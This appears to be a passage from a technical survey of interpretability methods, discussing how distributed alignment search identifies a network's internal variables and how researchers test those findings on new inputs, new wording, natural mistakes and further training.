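The most useful test would take two networks that give the same output for every input but compute it through different variables. A researcher would apply the same method to both, without knowing which is which, and try to match each network to its variables. The researcher couldn't tell them apart using accuracy or information that comes only from the task.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, that respond identically to inputs at a chosen delay, although one internal unit behaves differently in each. Trials that record only inputs and outputs at that delay could not tell the networks apart, however many were run.

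Sutter and colleagues' experiment with three pairs of objects was a small version of this test. Linear maps matched each network to its own variables, and non-linear maps did not. This is the best direct evidence that DAS can distinguish a network's variables from a rival set, but in both networks a linear map could find the true variables. Also, a researcher who tested only the wrong hypothesis might not have recognised its linear score, about 75 percent in one network, as a failure.

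Nobody seems to have run the test on language models or used it to compare DAS with SAEs. The closest recent work is *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). It introduces an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either, and tries it on toy and pre-trained language models. If the algorithm found a difference, researchers would know that one explanation can't fit both models, but not which variables each one uses.

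Compilers would make a larger version fairly easy to build. A researcher could compile one program that averages the marks for "x" directly and another that counts them and then divides. The researcher could then rotate each network's residual stream and adjust the weights to match, which would spread the variables over many neurons without changing what the network computes. DAS would have to find the count in the second network and reject it in the first, even though the count can be computed from the first network's share and position.

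## Testing whether the finding predicts behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can look up the variables of a compiled network, but not those of an ordinary language model. They can still test a claim about the model's variables on inputs that weren't used to find them. Geiger and colleagues argue that a mapping that picks out the network's own variables should predict its behaviour on new inputs well, while one foreign to the way the network works is unlikely to.

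### Why the network's own variables should carry over

Suppose the lookup table for the toy layer covers only 2 * (3 + 5) and 3 * (2 + 1), and the network then receives 4 * (1 + 1). The activation is (3, −1), with total 2 and difference 4. The direction "first plus second" gives the right inner sum, although nobody fitted it to this problem. Swapping that sum into 2 * (3 + 5) gives the activation (2, 0), and the network outputs 4, which is 2 * (1 + 1). The lookup table also needs an entry for (3, −1), but the first two problems don't determine what that entry should be.

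To handle a new input with a familiar algorithm, a network has to set the algorithm's variables to the right values from that input, so that the later steps can run as before. If the network really computes with a variable, its own processing sets that variable's value. Geiger and colleagues also expect compact algorithms to be useful guesses, because learning systems seem to favour compact solutions to hard problems. They support these claims with argument rather than experiment.

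New inputs can differ from the old ones in several ways:

| What changes | Example for the inner sum | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | New numbers, such as 7 * (4 + 6) | The map memorised its training examples |
| The wording | "Twice the sum of three and five" | The subspace depends on the format of the prompt |
| The task | "Is 3 + 5 more than 7?" | The subspace is tied to multiplication |
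| The network | Further training on brackets with subtraction | The network does not build on this variable when it learns |

The tests become more demanding down the table. A held-out IIA usually covers only new examples.

### New prompts for Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tested changes of wording on Alpaca, the model that judged whether a price falls within a range. In each check they kept the rotation that DAS had learned and changed the prompt:

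- They trained a rotation for "is the price above the lower bound?" on the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 94 percent on the first range and 95 percent on the second, in line with Alpaca's own accuracy on each.
- They put irrelevant text from GPT-4 in front of the instruction. The best IIA for the hypothesis with both bounds was 83 percent, compared with 86 percent on the original prompts.
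- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The best IIA was again 83 percent.

With only one range in training, the subspace might have recorded whether the price was above 5.49, whatever the instruction said. The new range rules out this plausible alternative. Suppose the range is now 2.51 to 5.51, the base price is 1.00 and the source price is 4.00. The hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the answer from "no" to "yes". If the subspace only recorded whether the price was above 5.49, it would have the same value for both prices, so the answer would stay "no".

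Changing the answer words helped show where Alpaca turns the variables into an answer. The alignment persisted at most sites, so the subspace there can't simply hold the word "yes". But the scores dropped in the top layers at the final position, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that Alpaca has merged the variables with the answer words by then.

An alignment from a randomly initialised network failed all of these checks. But Alpaca was comparing a price with a range in all of them, so the checks show little about whether it uses the same variables in other tasks.

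### Predicting when a model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal variables to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. They studied five tasks and altered each in two ways that made the model less accurate, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

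1. Use DAS to find the subspace for a variable on ordinary inputs.
2. Take the new input as the source and several familiar inputs as bases.
3. Swap the variable from the new input into each base.
4. Measure how well the outputs match the expected ones. The better the match, the more likely it is that the model answered the new input correctly.

If the model has processed the new input with its usual algorithm, the resulting variable should also work in a familiar context.

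The score is the chance that a method ranks a correctly answered input above a wrongly answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. The comparison methods were the model's confidence in its answer and probes whose training doesn't require knowing which parts of the activation matter causally. The table shows one altered version of each task.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Best rival |
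|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Indirect object, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| RAVEL facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Instruction following, new phrasing | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 14 percent over earlier methods. It had no consistent lead on unaltered inputs. On the price task, for example, a probe at the last prompt token scored 0.955, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.907.

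Some of the improvement may come from the method rather than the variables, because counterfactual simulation runs the model many times for each prediction. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on different parts of the activation. Over the ten altered settings, probes for correctness averaged 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 at the last token and 0.68 on the parts outside the variables' subspaces. The probes on the causal variables did better than those at the last token only in the price, indirect-object and RAVEL tasks. In the other two, the last-token probes did equally well, apparently because the causal variables were there too.

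The study also shows that a high IIA doesn't guarantee good predictions. Subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship broke down as IIA approached 100 percent. Intervening on some subspaces in early layers controlled the model's output very well, yet those subspaces predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables in these subspaces whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They recommend that researchers choosing between two alignments with a similar IIA prefer the one that better predicts the model's behaviour.

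Because the causal models came from earlier studies, these results support the choice of subspace more than the choice of label. The multiple-choice exam mixes subjects as different as law and algebra, so its causal model covers little more than the question format.

### From one grammatical construction to another

Linguists group constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place and leaves a gap. In "The bagel, I liked", the phrase "the bagel" comes at the start instead of after "liked". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether language models treat seven such constructions alike.

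A sentence can end after "I know who the man liked", but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction that makes a model end the second sentence when they copy its value from the first sentence into the second. They then tried directions like this on other constructions, such as the pair "It was the boy that the man liked" and "It was clear that the man liked". A direction that encodes gaps in general should work there too.

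They trained interventions in Pythia models on either one construction or all but one, and measured the effect on the same logarithmic scale as CausalGym. The averages below are derived from their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which used interventions trained on all but one construction. Animacy is whether the missing object is a person ("who") or a thing ("what").

| Test sentences | Effect at the filler ("who" or "that") | Effect at the verb |
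|---|---|---|
| Trained construction, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Trained construction, other animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, the direction worked almost as well on a new construction as on the ones in training. Larger models gave similar results.

Two controls make a trivial explanation less likely. One used subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, so the model again had to choose between ending the sentence and continuing with "him". If the direction had encoded only "no object comes next", it should have transferred to this control. In single-clause sentences, both controls showed significantly less transfer than the filler-gap constructions at every position.

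However, the results don't match the linguists' category exactly. Changing "who" to "what" weakened the intervention more than changing the construction did, although standard accounts of these constructions give animacy no important role. Directions from short sentences also transferred poorly to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The effect fell at the first verb and recovered only towards the second verb.

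Transfer also varied between constructions. Directions from common constructions tended to work on others, and directions from other constructions tended to work on rare ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model handles rare constructions with mechanisms it learned from similar, common ones. Relative clauses were the most common construction, but their directions transferred little to others, which the researchers attribute to grammatical differences. The explanation based on frequency is still closer to a hypothesis, because the study tested only seven constructions and estimated their frequencies from a separate collection of web text.

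These constructions therefore seem to share something in the models that "filler-gap" describes fairly well. The imperfect transfer could mean that the models have only a noisy version of the human category. Boguraev and colleagues add that the category may be just as fuzzy in people.

### What the variable holds when the network is wrong

A network's natural mistakes provide another test, because nobody trained the alignment to produce them. If the network relies on a variable, some of its wrong answers should come from wrong values of that variable.

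In the earlier example, a network answered 14 to 2 * (3 + 5), perhaps because its inner sum was 7 instead of 8. Two swaps can check this:

1. Use the failed run as the source and 3 * (2 + 1), which the network gets right, as the base. If the subspace held 7, the output should be 21. If it held 8, the output should be 24, and the mistake happened elsewhere.
2. Use the failed run as the base and 1 * (4 + 4) as the source. If only the inner sum was wrong, inserting 8 should correct the answer to 16.

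If the network answers wrongly while the subspace holds the right value, that wouldn't refute the hypothesis, since the network may have multiplied wrongly afterwards. The evidence against the hypothesis would be stronger if the subspace often held a wrong value when the network answered correctly. Mistakes such as carrying when two digits sum to 9 would suit this test well, because a wrong carry predicts which digit of the answer will be wrong.

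Two of the studies above come close to this test. For the hypothesis with both bounds, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 88 percent on problems that Alpaca got right, compared with the 71 percent mentioned above for those it got wrong. Their labels assume that the variables hold the right values, so the score would fall if the values were wrong or if Alpaca made a mistake later in the computation, and it doesn't distinguish between the two. They also point out that a causal model that explained a network's errors could reach an IIA of 100 percent even if the network were often wrong, and they call for more work on modelling errors.

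The first of the two swaps is the method of Huang and colleagues, which swaps the variable out of runs that went wrong. In the indirect-object task, the variable records which of two names is relevant. Its expected value can come either from the sentence or from the model's own answer. If it comes from the sentence, a failed swap suggests that the subspace held the wrong position. If it comes from a wrong answer, a failed swap suggests that the subspace did not hold the position behind that answer and that the mistake arose elsewhere. The score of 0.997 shows that the method separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can't show which of these explains a failed swap.

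### Behaviour after further training

None of these tests change the network's weights. To test a prediction about further learning, researchers could take a network that has only seen additions in brackets and train it briefly on problems like 2 * (9 − 4). If its variable is "value of the bracket", the network may learn to put 5 into the subspace it already uses. If the variable is tied to addition, the network may need to learn a new representation. Researchers could write down both predictions before training.

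A failed prediction would be hard to interpret, because training might have moved a variable that was there before. Geiger and colleagues accept that such predictions need some account of how the network learns, which causal abstraction alone doesn't provide.

### Wrong mappings that also generalise

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem about unrestricted maps, and they call the map in the proof a form of extreme overfitting. They think generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of research. Their experiment with separate sets of names supports this view, because no map generalised to new names in the untrained Pythia model.

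Sutter and colleagues found that some of their non-linear maps also worked on new inputs in networks with random weights, and in a network trained to hold a competing set of variables. They leave open why these maps generalise so well.

One likely reason is that these maps learn a rule, and a rule can work on new inputs whether or not the network uses it. A useful test should depend on something the network has learned but the map hasn't. New names meet this condition because Pythia learned about many names in training, while the map was trained on only some of them. But new random objects don't, because a map that has learned to compare two vectors can compare any others in the same way. A DAS direction can learn much less, so its success on a new grammatical construction is harder to attribute to the direction itself.

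Potts, who co-wrote the study of correctness and the filler-gap study, considers tests on new cases the best defence against spurious results but sees two limits. Training a method on every relevant case would give the strongest guarantee of having found causal structure, but would leave no hard cases to distinguish real from spurious structure. Potts also doubts that a hard generalisation test alone can overcome the theorem. Some unrestricted map will pass however hard the test inputs are, so researchers still have to limit the maps they allow.

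### Close proxies

A human category can also generalise well because it nearly matches the network's own. If every test of equality uses shapes and faces, success supports only what Geiger and colleagues call "sameness within some limited domain". More examples from that domain won't show where the category stops predicting the network's behaviour.

Alpaca might track whether a price is above the lower bound by some margin, say at least five cents, instead of whether it is above the bound at all. With random prices between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, these two variables would differ for only about one price in 200. Adding irrelevant text or changing the answer words doesn't make such prices more common, so both variables would get almost the same IIA in those checks. Researchers would have to test prices one or two cents above the bound to tell the variables apart. Alpaca's natural mistakes could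 also help, since they should cluster just above the bound if the model needs a margin.
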